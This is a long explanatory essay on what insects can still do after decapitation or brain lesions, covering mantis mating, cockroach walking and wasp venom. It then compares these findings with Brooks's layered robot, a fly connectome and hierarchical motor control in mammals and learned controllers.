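Before he copulates, an intact male Chinese mantis follows a female's airborne scent, approaches her with great care, courts her by rhythmically bending his abdomen and then leaps onto her back (Brown, Muntz and Ladowski, 2012, *Low Mate Encounter Rate Increases Male Risk Taking*). Males that have met females recently approach more slowly, and leap from further away, when a female is hungry and facing them.

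Without eyes or antennae, a headless male cannot find a female, approach her or direct a courtship display at her. He can still perform the last stage of mating, but this is useful only if he is already in contact with a female. The males that embraced any rounded object had evidently also lost the ability to choose a partner. UC ANR describes a pair that the entomologist Jay Rosenheim photographed after they were found in his garden. The female had eaten the male's head, but he was still clinging to her and tried several times to resume copulation.

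Estimates of how often females eat males vary with the species and with what researchers count. According to Brown and colleagues, females of the mantis genus *Ciulfina* never eat males, while the upper estimate for one Australian species is about 46 per cent of mating attempts. They watched 74 pairs of Chinese mantises for up to six hours each. Well-fed females ate only one male. Hungry females ate just over 20 per cent of the males that had met a female every day and nearly 80 per cent of those that had met none for five days. The lower figure is close to estimates from the wild, and the higher one may be partly due to the cage, which made it harder for males to escape.

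Only some of the male mantises that females eat mate without their heads. *A long-read draft assembly of the Chinese mantis* cites field observations in which females fed on the male during copulation in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. PBS's *Praying mantis hanky panky is way weirder than you think* reports that the mantis researcher Maxwell saw females eat the male in about a quarter of encounters. Some of those males died before they reached the female, and about half of those killed while trying to mate lost their heads and carried on. If these figures describe the same encounters, headless mating occurred in at most one in eight.

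### Is headless mating an adaptation?

Many writers have claimed that male mantises evolved the ability to mate without a head because females so often bite it off. The Japanese zoologists Aoki and Takeishi reached this conclusion in 1927 and illustrated it with photographs of headless males mating, captioned "Naturel copulation".

Prete and Wolfe object that headless female mantises can also build a good egg case. Aoki and Takeishi knew this but didn't consider it significant for evolution. Nobody thinks females evolved to lay eggs headless because males kept decapitating them, so the male's ability to mate headless may not need a special explanation either. Prete and Wolfe think mantises are opportunistic predators that sometimes eat each other, and that the species survives despite this.

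Roeder agreed that cannibalism was not inevitable. He thought it depended on how well fed the female was and whether she noticed the male moving. Prete and Wolfe wonder why his work was nevertheless used to support the popular story, but he was partly responsible. In his 1935 paper, he wrote in one place that the female usually seizes the male by the forelegs or the head, and in another that she attacks the head first. The 1960 cockroach paper, which he co-wrote, says that females "often" behead males before mating under natural conditions.

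Headless mating could have existed before cannibalism gave it any use. Headless male crickets can also perform copulatory movements, so the ability is not unique to mantises. But a male that is losing his head still gains if he fertilises some eggs before he dies, so natural selection could have strengthened an existing ability. Comparing headless males from highly cannibalistic species with headless males of *Ciulfina* could test this. If cannibalism has shaped the response, it should be stronger in the cannibalistic species.

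### Egg-laying without a head

Egg-laying is also a better test of whether losing the head releases a behaviour from inhibition. A female grasshopper digs a hole for her eggs by rhythmically moving the valves of her ovipositor, an organ at the end of the abdomen. Thompson (1986), in *Oviposition Digging in the Grasshopper II. Descending Neural Control*, found that cutting the nerve cord just behind the thorax started this rhythm every time in mature females, usually after several seconds. But damaged nerve fibres can fire or leak chemical messengers, so the cut might have excited the digging circuit rather than freed it from inhibition.

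Thompson therefore blocked the cord without cutting it, by cooling a stretch of it with salt solution at 3°C, which stops nerve fibres from conducting. The ovipositor began to twitch within 30 to 45 seconds and then settled into the digging rhythm. The digging stopped immediately when she replaced the cold solution with a warm one. Warming would not have repaired an injury, so this is strong evidence that the block had released the digging from inhibition. In grasshoppers whose cords she had already cut, two seconds of electrical stimulation to the severed end stopped the digging for more than two minutes.

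Decapitation was much less effective than the cut behind the thorax. Only 37 per cent of 54 decapitated females moved their ovipositors, and the movements were usually irregular and rarely lasted more than about ten minutes. When Thompson made a second cut behind the thorax, regular digging began at once. In the three animals she measured, the average cycle fell from about nine seconds to four and a half. Some of the inhibition must therefore come from the thorax. She also decapitated grasshoppers that were already digging. They stopped, although decapitation is supposed to release the behaviour, and started again when she cut the cord behind the thorax.

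Decapitation also sharply reduces egg-laying in the oriental fruit fly. In *Is the Natural Instinct to Oviposit in Mated Female Oriental Fruit Fly*, Vyas, Parepally and Jayanthi (2022) put intact and headless mated females on plates of agar jelly for 24 hours, with ten plates for each condition. Intact flies laid 45 clusters of eggs in total, and headless flies laid four. On plates smeared with γ-octalactone, an odour that stimulates egg-laying, intact flies laid 34 clusters and headless flies laid six.

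Vyas and colleagues conclude that headless flies still respond to the odour, and they suggest that a "maternal urge" might drive the egg-laying. The evidence is thin, because an increase from four clusters to six could easily be chance. They also point out that headless and intact flies did not differ significantly when the odour was present (P = 0.11), but with so few plates this is no reason to think the two groups were alike. Their recordings from detached ovipositors are more interesting, because the ovipositor responded electrically to the odour, though less strongly than the antennae did. A headless fly may therefore be able to detect a good place for its eggs.

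In other insects, the effect of decapitation on egg-laying varies even between close relatives. Vyas and colleagues cite earlier work in which three species of *Drosophila* laid eggs after decapitation and two did not. Decapitation starts egg-laying in crane flies and stops it in the western corn rootworm, a beetle.

### Crickets without a brain

Matsumoto and Sakai's operation removed less than decapitation does. They chilled male crickets, cut the nerve bundles in front of the gnathal ganglion, and took out the brain, the corpora cardiaca and another pair of hormone glands. The gnathal ganglion stayed in place, still connected to the nerve cord.

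Male crickets copulate from underneath. When a female steps onto his back, the male walks backwards beneath her, vibrating his cerci and feeling for a plate on the underside of her abdomen. Then he plants his feet and thrusts his abdomen back and forth until he hooks the plate. Matsumoto and Sakai imitated the female by holding a plasticine model of her abdomen against the male's back and cerci. Males could not hook the plasticine, so they kept thrusting. Intact males typically made 34 thrusts in about 18 seconds.

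The males usually did nothing for a few minutes after losing their brains, then backed up and thrust at the model much as before. Two minutes after the operation, those that responded took 0.55 seconds per thrust, about the same as intact males. By 12 minutes they took 0.93 seconds, and after about 20 minutes the time levelled off at roughly twice the original. They made about as many thrusts as before, so each attempt lasted longer. Most males kept responding for more than an hour.

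The males also often backed away at a slight touch, and the experimenters sometimes had to move or vibrate the model before the males would thrust. The males failed to push out their genitals because the operation had lowered the pressure of their haemolymph. The thrusts might not have achieved anything with a real female.

An injection of octopamine, the chemical that also made headless flies step, brought the crickets' thrusts back to full speed, which suggests that the slowing was not a sign that they were dying. At the highest dose, the time per thrust fell from 1.14 seconds to 0.49. Serotonin, dopamine, adrenaline and noradrenaline had no effect. Octopamine did not make the crickets run faster from a pinch, so it was not stimulating every movement. Electrical stimulation of the nerve bundles in the neck also restored the speed for a few minutes, unless the researchers gave a drug that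 blocks octopamine. In intact males, the same drug increased the time per thrust from 0.44 seconds to 0.73.

Matsumoto and Sakai conclude that neurons descending from the brain keep the copulation circuit active by releasing octopamine inside the cord's nerve centres. The effective doses of octopamine were at least ten times higher than any concentration other researchers had measured in haemolymph, so they doubt that it acts as a circulating hormone. The evidence that the brain is the source is less complete, because stimulating the neck also excites neurons from the gnathal ganglion, and the missing glands might have contributed to the slowing.

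The brain also inhibits copulation. A male cricket ignores females for about an hour after mating, and a badly stressed male does not respond to them either. In earlier experiments, Matsumoto and Sakai removed the brains of males in each condition, and the males then responded to the model. Removing the brain alone is therefore enough to release the behaviour in crickets, whereas Roeder located the inhibitory centre of mantises and cockroaches in the gnathal ganglion. Decapitation would not have revealed this difference, because it removes both the brain and the gnathal ganglion.

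Male crickets without a brain still need a female, or a piece of plasticine, to trigger their copulatory thrusts. Matsumoto and Sakai describe copulation as a chain reaction in which touch on particular parts of the abdomen and cerci triggers the movements. The brain doesn't need to plan this sequence, because the female's body and the male's own movements provide the next stimulus.

### A song that female flies do not sing

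A male fruit fly courts by extending one wing and vibrating it to produce a song. Females do not sing, but Clyne and Miesenböck (2008), in *Sex-specific control and tuning of the pattern generator for courtship song*, tested whether they have the circuit for song. They used light to activate neurons in the thorax and abdomen that express *fruitless*, a gene that has different products in males and females and strongly influences sexual behaviour.

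*What makes a fruit fly sing*, in Yale Alumni Magazine, reports that the researchers' first results were encouraging but not definitive, so they cut off the flies' heads. Clyne explained that the head contains command centres for other behaviours that could interfere with mating. When the researchers stimulated headless females with light, the flies vibrated one wing as a singing male does. Someone who watched only intact females would have missed this ability, much as a test of a software agent can miss an ability that appears only with the right prompt or tools.

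Stimulation made flies of both sexes move their wings and produce sound. Males produced authentic song, but females did so only if Clyne and Miesenböck had engineered them to make the male *fruitless* product. The circuit therefore works differently in the two sexes, at least partly because of *fruitless*.

Clyne and Miesenböck conclude that normal females have a song-like motor programme but lack the commands to start it. The headless females support this, because they began to vibrate their wings when the light came on, not after decapitation alone. If only inhibition from the head kept females silent, decapitation should have been enough to start the vibration, as it is enough to start copulatory movements in a male mantis. The experiment does not identify the missing command, because the light activated a whole population of *fruitless* neurons and a natural command might use only a few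 of them.

Clyne told the magazine that the nervous system is "more or less unisex", with a switch that is on in males and off in females. The switch explains why females are silent, but not why their song differs from the male's when it is turned on.

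## Cockroaches: escape, learning and the loss of the drive to walk

A headless cockroach still turns away from a threat, and it may learn for a few minutes where to hold a leg, but it almost never starts walking by itself. Female fruit flies show a similar gap between being able to perform an act and starting it, since they have circuitry for a song that they never start.

### Escape turns without a head

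A cockroach that feels a puff of wind on its cerci turns and runs. *Are monoaminergic systems involved in the lethargy induced by a parasitoid wasp* (Weisel-Eichler and Libersat, 2002) describes the main circuit for this response, which lies behind the head. Sensory neurons in the cerci excite giant neurons in the last abdominal ganglion. The giant neurons run forward to the thorax, where they excite other neurons that activate the motor neurons of the legs.

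The turn is fast and orderly. High-speed films in *Organization of a complex movement* show that five or all six legs push against the ground together at the start. The body pivots around its rear end, then moves forward while still turning. By the end of the turn, the legs have switched to the tripod gait.

Schaefer and Ritzmann (2001), in *Descending Influences on Escape Behavior and Motor Pattern in the Cockroach*, found that decapitated cockroaches still turned in the correct direction. Their hind legs moved normally, their middle legs moved in the correct direction but not as far, and their front legs hardly moved. Muscle recordings showed that the fast motor neurons, which drive quick movements, were less active or silent in the weakened legs.

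The injury might have caused this weakness, so Schaefer and Ritzmann also blocked the nerve bundles in the neck with a removable sugar solution. The fast motor neurons again lost activity. For the same reason, Thompson cooled a grasshopper's nerve cord instead of cutting it. An escape turn probably ends too quickly for the head to direct it. More likely, the head normally sends a steady background signal that keeps the circuits in the thorax excitable, and the front legs depend on this signal most.

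Removing only the brain weakened the front and middle legs in the same way as removing the whole head, even though the gnathal ganglion was still connected to the thorax. The two operations were therefore about equally harmful to escape, but they affect walking very differently.

### Walking after cuts at two levels

Ridgel and Ritzmann (2005), in *Effects of neck and circumoesophageal connective lesions on posture and locomotion*, left the head attached and cut only nerve bundles, in the neck of some cockroaches and between the brain and the gnathal ganglion in others. The cockroaches with neck cuts still swallowed food placed at their mouths. The researchers kept some of them alive for up to three months on soy baby formula, so they could distinguish lasting losses from the immediate shock of surgery.

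After a neck cut, the cockroaches did not walk unless something touched them. When the researchers stroked them with a paintbrush, they took more steps per stroke each day until about the tenth day, and some moved forward. They then fell back to about two steps per stroke. The cockroaches readily righted themselves when placed on their backs, and two then took a few steps without being stroked, perhaps because the effort had excited the walking circuits.

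Their steps were also partly uncoordinated. In a tripod gait, each leg swings half a cycle after the leg opposite it and half a cycle after its neighbour on the same side. The cockroaches with neck cuts kept the half-cycle difference between left and right legs but mistimed their front, middle and hind legs relative to one another. Injections of octopamine or pilocarpine, another stimulant, produced more steps but did not correct the timing. If the head supplied only general excitation, the drugs should have improved both the number of steps and their timing. Ridgel and Ritzmann suggest that the gnathal ganglion strengthens the reflexes through which the legs influence one another.

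Cockroaches that had lost only the brain walked in a tripod gait for long periods, in one recording for two minutes without stopping. They dragged their antennae, bumped into objects more often than normal, and one of the motor neurons that straighten the leg fired fastest at the beginning of each burst instead of the end. But they could still start walking and coordinate their legs. Emanuel and colleagues conclude from lesions like these that the brain is mainly responsible for starting, regulating and probably stopping a walk, and the gnathal ganglion for coordinating it.

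### Can the nerve cord learn?

Headless cockroaches and locusts can right themselves, so nerve centres near the legs must control much of the insect's posture, as Horridge pointed out in 1962 in *Learning of leg position by headless insects*. *Learning of leg position by the ventral nerve cord in headless insects* describes how Horridge tested whether these centres could also learn. He hung up a headless cockroach or locust so that one leg received repeated shocks for as long as the foot was below a certain height. Over about half an hour, the insect held its leg up for longer and longer and received fewer shocks.

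Shocks alone might make an insect raise its leg, regardless of the leg's position. Horridge therefore wired each trained insect to a partner, called a yoked control, that received the same shocks wherever its own foot was. After 40 to 45 minutes, Horridge separated the pair, so that each insect received a shock only when its own foot dropped. The trained insects received fewer shocks than their partners, especially at first. The result was similar when Horridge trained one leg and tested another on a different segment. Horridge concluded that the ventral ganglia can associate a leg position with punishment without a brain.

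The psychologist Russell Church objected to yoked controls on statistical grounds, and in 1976 he and Lerner applied that objection to headless cockroaches. Willner (1978), in *What does the headless cockroach remember?*, explains that in this arrangement the trained animal stops the shocks for both animals when it lifts its leg, while a leg lift by its partner has no effect on the shocks.

Suppose shocks make a leg jerk up and stay up for a while, and some cockroaches need three shocks for this while others need ten. If the trained animal is the more sensitive of the pair, the shocks stop after three, when its partner's leg is still down. If it is the less sensitive one, the shocks continue until both legs are up. Over many pairs, trained animals will raise their legs more often than their partners even if none of them learns anything.

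When Willner tested memory, he found another problem, which was that the cockroaches' legs sank back only slowly after training. He trained headless cockroaches for six minutes, switched off the shocks for up to three hours, and then trained them again. Those retrained within half an hour received fewer shocks than they had the first time, but a cockroach whose leg was still high had an easier task. Once Willner allowed for this, the time since training made no significant difference. He also cites an earlier experiment in which legs attached to a single isolated ganglion seemed to retain their training for 15 minutes. The results were very similar when the experimenters had removed the ganglion, so the experiment can't have been measuring a memory stored there.

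When Willner gave the partners the chance to avoid shocks, they learned much more slowly than cockroaches that had never been shocked. The difference in Horridge's final test may therefore come partly from harm to the partners. If the shocks had made the partners less responsive in general, that could also explain why the result carried over to another leg. The impairment lasted up to an hour, and Willner thought it might be a genuine memory, perhaps a form of habituation, in which an animal responds less and less to a repeated stimulus.

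The best evidence for learning in headless cockroaches comes from Willner's attempt to teach them the opposite movement. He gave them shocks whenever the foot was out of a dish of salt water. Brief shocks of 0.2 milliseconds usually made the leg jerk upwards, which should have kept the foot out of the water, yet the cockroaches gradually kept it in for longer. They did better with shocks of 2 milliseconds, but these also pushed the leg steadily downwards, so that result is less convincing. Even the result with brief shocks has a possible simpler explanation, because an insect that moved its leg whenever it was shocked and otherwise held still would also end up with its foot in the water.

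Whatever the headless cockroaches learned did not last 15 minutes. After that break, those trained to lower a leg needed as much training as before to learn it again, and they had no special difficulty learning to lift it instead. Cockroaches that had to switch to lifting immediately received about 128 shocks on average, compared with 68 after a 15-minute break. Willner takes this as a sign of short-lived memory, though lifting would also have been harder if the leg was still low. Intact cockroaches in other studies retained a conditioned response for up to eight days.

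Booker and Quinn (1981), in *Conditioning of leg position in normal and mutant Drosophila*, repeated the leg-lifting experiment with fruit flies. More than 90 per cent of normal headless flies reached the standard for learning. Flies with the mutations *dunce*, *cabbage* and *turnip*, which researchers had first identified in flies that failed to learn about odours, tended to do poorly. This is harder to explain as a reflex, because a leg reflex has no obvious reason to depend on genes needed for learning about smells. The mutations might still have made the flies weaker or less sensitive to shock. Tully and Quinn add that headless flies can learn either to retract their legs or to extend them.

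Drug experiments suggest that this learning differs from ordinary memory. In vertebrates, drugs that block protein production usually impair long-term memory but not initial learning. Lovell's *Effects of Cycloheximide, a Protein Synthesis Inhibitor, on Learning and Retention* reports that in earlier experiments on headless cockroaches, such drugs slowed learning and had no observed effect on retention. A spinal cord may retain learning better. ScienceAlert describes a recent experiment with pairs of mice whose hind legs were disconnected from the brain. One mouse in each pair learned to hold up its legs, and the effect persisted when the researchers swapped the roles a day later.

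While the shocks continue, an insect's nerve cord can probably adjust a leg's position in either direction according to the consequences. There is little reason to think it retains what it learned for more than a few minutes. Willner kept an open mind about whether headless cockroaches learn at all.

### The jewel wasp's sting

The jewel wasp, *Ampulex compressa*, uses venom to stop a cockroach from starting to walk on its own, without cutting its brain or nerve cord. Libersat and Gal describe the process in *Wasp Voodoo Rituals, Venom-Cocktails, and the Zombification of Cockroach Hosts*. The wasp first stings the thorax, which disables the front legs for a minute or two, and then stings the brain and gnathal ganglion through the neck. For the next half hour, the cockroach grooms itself while the wasp searches for a nest. When the wasp returns, it bites off the cockroach's antennae and drinks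 from the stumps. It then leads the cockroach by one stump to the nest, and the cockroach walks there on its own legs. The wasp lays an egg on the cockroach's leg and seals the entrance while the cockroach stays inside, where the larva later eats it alive.

A sting that weakened the whole animal would also make it walk less, so Weisel-Eichler and Libersat tested other behaviours a day after the sting. Stung cockroaches groomed about as much as normal ones and turned over just as quickly when placed on their backs. All eight held in a wind tunnel flew. But stung cockroaches walked and ran much less than normal ones in an open arena, and none ran away from a light touch, whereas every normal cockroach did.

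Cockroaches injected with reserpine, a drug that depletes octopamine, dopamine and serotonin, also walked little and failed to escape, but they righted themselves slowly and none flew. The righting and flying tests could therefore detect a more general impairment, which makes it more convincing that the stung animals showed none.

Gal and Libersat (2010), in *A Wasp Manipulates Neuronal Activity in the Sub-Esophageal Ganglion*, then tried to reproduce the effect without a wasp by injecting either venom or procaine, a local anaesthetic, into one of the two head centres. For procaine, the table compares the same cockroaches before and after the injection. For venom, it compares cockroaches that received venom with others that received salt solution.

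| Injection | Spontaneous walking without it | Spontaneous walking with it | Escape distance without it | Escape distance with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procaine, gnathal ganglion | 4.4 min | 0.4 min | 30 cm | 2 cm |
| Procaine, brain | 4.2 min | 5.9 min | 30 cm | 30 cm |
| Venom, gnathal ganglion | 7.0 min | 0.1 min | 27 cm | 1.5 cm |
| Venom, brain | 3.2 min | 11.1 min | 30 cm | 30 cm |

Cockroaches stung naturally by a wasp walked for 0.1 minutes and fled 0.8 centimetres, almost the same as those with venom injected into the gnathal ganglion. The apparent increases in walking after brain injections were not statistically significant, and each venom group had only five cockroaches. Procaine's effect on the gnathal ganglion wore off within an hour, so the injection had not done permanent damage.

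Gal and Libersat also recorded from the gnathal ganglion. Its neurons fired about 56 times a second in stung cockroaches, compared with 110 in normal cockroaches. The neurons of stung cockroaches responded less to wind on the cerci or a touch on the antenna, but the response peaked after the same delay, which suggests that signals from the sense organs were still arriving normally.

### Reduced drive with working legs

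Libersat's group concludes that the venom reduces the cockroach's drive to walk. "Drive" here means how readily the animal starts walking and how long it continues, not a feeling. According to Libersat and Gal, the venom raises the threshold for starting to walk and shortens walks, but does not affect the circuits that generate the stepping pattern.

Several findings support this. A cockroach that follows a wasp to its nest must still have working legs and stepping circuits. Weisel-Eichler and Libersat describe earlier experiments in which the venom had no effect on the leg's motor neurons, its muscles or the connections between them. The strongest evidence comes from Libersat and Gal, who report that injecting a drug that imitates octopamine into the middle of a stung cockroach's brain partly restored walking. An injection there could not have repaired a broken stepping circuit in the thorax.

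The motor circuits can still produce walking, but they do not work normally. Emanuel and colleagues report that a motor neuron involved in posture fires much less in stung cockroaches. The venom may also suppress responses to harmful stimuli, as well as the drive to walk. *Suppression of host nocifensive behavior by parasitoid wasp venom* notes that the cockroach does not react when the wasp breaks its antennae or the larva pierces its skin. If the venom does suppress these responses, some failures to escape might have little to do with walking.

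Researchers also disagree about where in the head the venom acts. The 2010 injections suggest that it acts in the gnathal ganglion, but Rana, Adams and Libersat (2023), in *Parasitoid wasp venom re-programs host behavior*, note that signals from the brain have to pass through this ganglion to reach the thorax. Procaine would block those signals too. They also report that about 80 per cent of the venom goes into the brain, concentrated around the central complex, a structure that helps to control walking and turning.

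When Rana and colleagues injected venom into the central complex, its neurons became less active for about ten minutes, recovered for up to 25 minutes, and then became less active again for up to two hours. Descending neurons were also less active in cockroaches stung by wasps. Venom injected into the brain in 2010 did not stop cockroaches from walking, possibly because those injections missed the central complex or also affected other structures. Emanuel and colleagues report that injecting procaine into the central complex reduces walking, while injecting it into the mushroom bodies, another part of the brain, increases it.

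A stung cockroach can still walk behind a wasp, but one whose neck has been cut can't coordinate its front, middle and hind legs properly. This may be because the venom only halves the gnathal ganglion's activity, while cutting the neck removes the ganglion's influence completely.

A headless cockroach makes an escape turn, while a stung cockroach, with its head still attached, fails to escape. The experiments behind these results measured different things. Schaefer and Ritzmann looked at the first movements of the legs, while Gal and Libersat measured how far the animal ran. A stung cockroach does jump on the spot if a stimulus is strong enough, but it does not then run. The start of an escape may therefore survive both the sting and decapitation, while the run that normally follows depends on signals from the head.

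## Robots built in layers, and the fly wiring that resembles them

A cockroach stung by a jewel wasp can still walk, but it rarely starts walking on its own. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks built a robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a similar division. One layer of its control system moved it away from obstacles and another made it set off unprompted, so he could run the first without the second.

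Most roboticists at the time instead divided control into sensing, planning and execution, according to *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998). The sensing system builds a model of the world, the planner uses the model to choose what to do, and the execution system carries out the plan. Each stage works on the output of the one before. If the planner is deleted, the sensors and motors still work, but the motors receive no commands and the robot stands still.

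Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, points out that a pipeline can't run until engineers have built every stage. He also wanted a robot that would keep behaving sensibly when some of its parts failed. He therefore divided the control system by behaviour. Level 0 avoids contact with objects, level 1 wanders, and level 2 explores by heading for distant places that look reachable. He listed five more levels, including making maps and planning changes to the world, but had not built them. Engineers add each new layer on top of a finished and tested system, which they never alter. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture because higher layers can subsume, or take over, the roles of lower ones.

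### Avoiding, wandering and exploring

The robot was about 43 centimetres wide and 76 centimetres tall, with a ring of twelve sonar sensors. Most of the computing took place on a separate machine that communicated with it by radio. Level 0 works like this:

1. A module called Sonar turns the echoes into a map of the obstacles around the robot.
2. Feelforce treats every obstacle as if it pushed the robot away, and adds up the pushes. The push weakens with the square of the distance, so an obstacle one metre away counts four times as much as one at two metres.
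3. If the total is large enough, Runaway sends a command to turn and move away.
4. Meanwhile, Collide stops the robot whenever something is directly ahead.

Level 1 adds two modules, Wander and Avoid. Wander picks a new heading about every ten seconds, and Avoid adjusts that heading using the total push from Feelforce, so that the robot steers around obstacles early. Avoid and Runaway may then send conflicting commands to the motors. Brooks resolved the conflict with suppression, in which a signal from a higher layer replaces the messages going into a lower module for a fixed time. He also used inhibition, which blocks a module's output without replacing it. In both cases the lower layer keeps computing as before.

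Level 2 starts when the robot has been idle for a few seconds. It inhibits wandering while the robot looks for a corridor of free space, and then a module called Pathplan sends the Avoid module headings that lead down the corridor. These headings suppress the random ones from Wander, but Avoid still adjusts them if an obstacle is in the way. Brooks meant to find corridors with a pair of cameras, but that software was unfinished, so he used sonar.

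Pathplan is a modest planner. If it stops sending headings, the suppression soon expires and Wander's headings get through again. In a simulation, the robot reached the second of two goals, received no more, and went back to wandering. This return to wandering is a form of release, like the longer walking bouts of insects that have lost only the brain.

Brooks tested the robot's lower layers without the higher ones, which is much like damaging a running robot, though he did not do that. With level 0 alone, the robot moved to a large empty space and stayed there until something approached. Two people could herd it through doors and between rows of disk drives. All of its movement was evoked by its surroundings. With level 1 added, it also wandered spontaneously, setting off in a random direction after a few seconds. With level 2, it headed for the most distant point it could find and went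 around people who walked in front of it. Brooks reports no collisions in several hours of operation, though he adds that the people in its way had been careful to move slowly.

A higher layer does no harm if it fails by sending nothing, but a broken Pathplan that kept sending bad headings would also keep suppressing Wander. The robot would still avoid the furniture but go to the wrong places.

The higher layers also depend on the lower ones, but not the reverse. Level 0 has a complete route from sensors to motors. Level 1 uses the total push that level 0 calculates, along with the modules that drive the wheels, and level 2 sends its headings through level 1. Brooks could remove layers from the top and still have a working robot, but removing level 0 would have stopped everything. The robot's simple behaviour survived without the planner because he had designed it that way, whereas biologists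 have to find out how an insect's nervous system divides the work.

### Measuring influence in the fly

Bates and colleagues explicitly compare the fly with Brooks's robot in their paper mapping the fly's brain and nerve cord, published in *Nature* in June 2026. The map covers about 160,000 neurons, too many for anyone to trace every route from a sense organ to a muscle, so they calculated how strongly each neuron should influence every other. This gave about 24 billion scores.

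The calculation imagines a steady signal injected into one neuron and works out how much of it reaches the rest. Each neuron's activity is the injected signal, if it receives one, plus the activity of the neurons that connect to it. Each connection counts in proportion to its share of the receiving neuron's input synapses. Once the activity has settled,

*r* = *s* + *Wr*

where *r* lists the activity of all the neurons, *s* is the injected signal and *W* contains the shares. Replacing *r* on the right-hand side with the whole expression, again and again, gives

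*r* = *s* + *Ws* + *W*²*s* + *W*³*s* + …

The term *Ws* is the signal that arrives through direct connections, *W*²*s* is the signal that arrives through one neuron in between, and so on. Suppose neuron A supplies 20 per cent of the synapses onto B, and B supplies 10 per cent of those onto C. Before rescaling, this route contributes 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 of A's signal to C. Bates and colleagues rescale all the weights to keep the total finite, then take the logarithm of the result and add a constant to avoid negative scores. The score falls roughly linearly as the number of connections separating two neurons increases.

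The pharynx, which the fly uses to swallow, shows how strongly sensors influence nearby muscles. Its own sensory neurons have the strongest influence on its motor neurons, and each swallow changes what those sensors detect, so the two form a loop. Sensors in more distant parts of the body have weaker connections to these motor neurons. Those in the crop, where food collects, could slow swallowing when the crop fills too quickly.

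Bates and colleagues then sorted the ascending and descending neurons into 17 clusters by their connections. They linked most of the clusters to a behaviour, such as walking, grooming or responding to a threat. Researchers already knew the function of only about 9 per cent of these neurons, so most of the behaviour labels are inferences.

Some connections between clusters closely resemble Brooks's wires. The descending neuron DNp38 receives touch signals and can make opposing muscles in all the legs contract together, which would stiffen the legs. It also excites an ascending neuron that inhibits DNg100, the neuron that makes headless flies walk forwards when experimenters activate it. A sudden touch could therefore make the fly brace itself while blocking the command to walk.

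### Supervisors

Bates and colleagues divided the fly's brain and nerve cord into 13 networks of closely connected neurons. Ten of them had an above-average influence on at least one group of muscles, glands or organs. The other three were the network around the central complex, which the fly uses to navigate, and the left and right olfactory networks, which include most of the mushroom body, where the fly learns to associate smells with good or bad outcomes.

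These regions, which Bates and colleagues call supervisory, seem to oversee only some actions. For example, the descending neuron DNp42 makes a fly back away from something harmful. MBON20, a neuron that carries signals out of the mushroom body, can inhibit DNp42 and probably responds to smells that the fly has not learned to associate with harm. On this account, the fly can retreat without the mushroom body, whose role is to suppress the retreat when the smell is safe.

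In the older theory, which philosophers call the "classical sandwich", thinking comes between sensing and acting, as in a pipeline. Bates and colleagues argue against it partly by counting neurons. If the brain sent only simple commands to the body, it should need few descending neurons to carry them. But the fly's descending neurons outnumber the 1,031 neurons that control its muscles, glands and organs. A brain that controlled movements in detail would also need many, however, so the count is stronger evidence against the idea that the brain sends only a few simple commands than against central control.

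Wiring cannot demonstrate function, and the map is also incomplete. Only 18 per cent of its synapses have identified neurons on both sides. It comes from a single female fly, who was unusual in that she turned right 70 per cent of the time in a maze.

The calculation also treats every connection as positive, partly because researchers don't know whether some connections excite or inhibit. A high score between two clusters therefore can't show whether one recruits the other or suppresses it. This limits the comparison with Brooks, because that difference is central to a subsumption architecture. For individual circuits such as the one around DNp38, Bates and colleagues rely on predictions of which chemical each neuron releases.

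A low score also doesn't mean that a region matters little. In Brooks's robot, signals from Pathplan pass through Avoid before reaching the module that turns the wheels, while signals from Runaway go there directly. The same calculation would presumably give Pathplan the lower score, even though Pathplan determines where the robot ends up whenever it is active. In The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*, Rachel Wilson, one of the scientists behind the map, calls it "kind of a mystery" that the cognitive regions affect behaviour so much through such weak connections. Martha Bhattacharya, a neuroscientist who did not work on the map, wants experiments on the loops and clusters, because anatomy may not always predict what they do. Researchers have already found mismatches between wiring and function in flies and roundworms.

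Decapitation is a poor test of the comparison because many of the 13 networks extend through both the brain and the cord, so a cut at the neck severs them instead of removing a top layer. That may be one reason a headless fly does less than Brooks's robot did without level 2. The robot still wandered, while a headless fly is more like the robot with only level 0.

### How much a mammal can do without its higher layers

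Merel, Botvinick and Wayne (2019), in *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines*, call the property that Brooks designed "partial autonomy". A lower layer is partially autonomous if it can produce behaviour without input from above, which requires it to have enough information of its own. A walking controller, for instance, needs information about the position of the legs to keep the body upright, but it doesn't need information about the destination.

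Mammals also have partial autonomy, and how much depends on the cut. Some cats without a cerebrum still walk spontaneously. Others, cut at a slightly different level, walk only when an experimenter stimulates a particular region of the brainstem. Cats that have lost only the cortex, the outer layer of the cerebrum, do much better. In the first days after surgery, they may walk into a corner and keep pushing their heads against the wall. Later they turn aside after touching an obstacle with their whiskers. Male rodents without a cortex can mate and father pups.

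The effect of losing cortex also depends on the species. In the nineteenth century, Friedrich Goltz found that dogs without a cortex behaved fairly normally, while David Ferrier found that a monkey was partly paralysed after losing only its motor cortex. The two results seemed to conflict, but primates rely more than dogs do on the cortex to control movement, especially of the hands.

An easy test can hide a loss, as with the cockroaches that failed only on a steep slope. Merel and colleagues describe rats with damage to the motor cortex on both sides that crossed a stable obstacle course about as well as intact rats. When the obstacles moved unexpectedly, the damaged rats could not adapt quickly.

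### Low-level controllers that learn

Brooks wrote every module by hand, but in *Learning and Transfer of Modulated Locomotor Controllers*, Heess, Wayne and colleagues (2016) trained two layers for three simulated bodies: a snake with six segments, a four-legged creature and a humanoid. They compare the lower layer to a spinal cord. It receives information about the body, such as joint angles and contact with the ground, and sends commands to the joints at every time step. Only the upper layer, the high-level controller, receives information about the goal. Every ten time steps, it sends the lower layer a new set of ten numbers that modify the body's movements.

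The two layers first learned a simple task together. The snake and the four-legged creature had to reach a target, and the humanoid had to walk straight or in a circle. Heess and colleagues then threw away the high-level controller, froze the low-level one so that it could no longer learn, and trained a new high-level controller for each harder task. The snake had to swim through a canyon, the four-legged creature had to push a ball into a goal, and the humanoid had to walk through a series of gates.

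These tasks gave a reward only for success. Networks trained from scratch failed at most of them because random joint movements almost never earned a reward. When the new high-level controller sent random commands to the frozen low-level controller, the whole body moved around, so the new controller sometimes succeeded by chance and could learn from those successes. The results for the humanoid were less reliable, and some of its low-level controllers were much harder to reuse than others.

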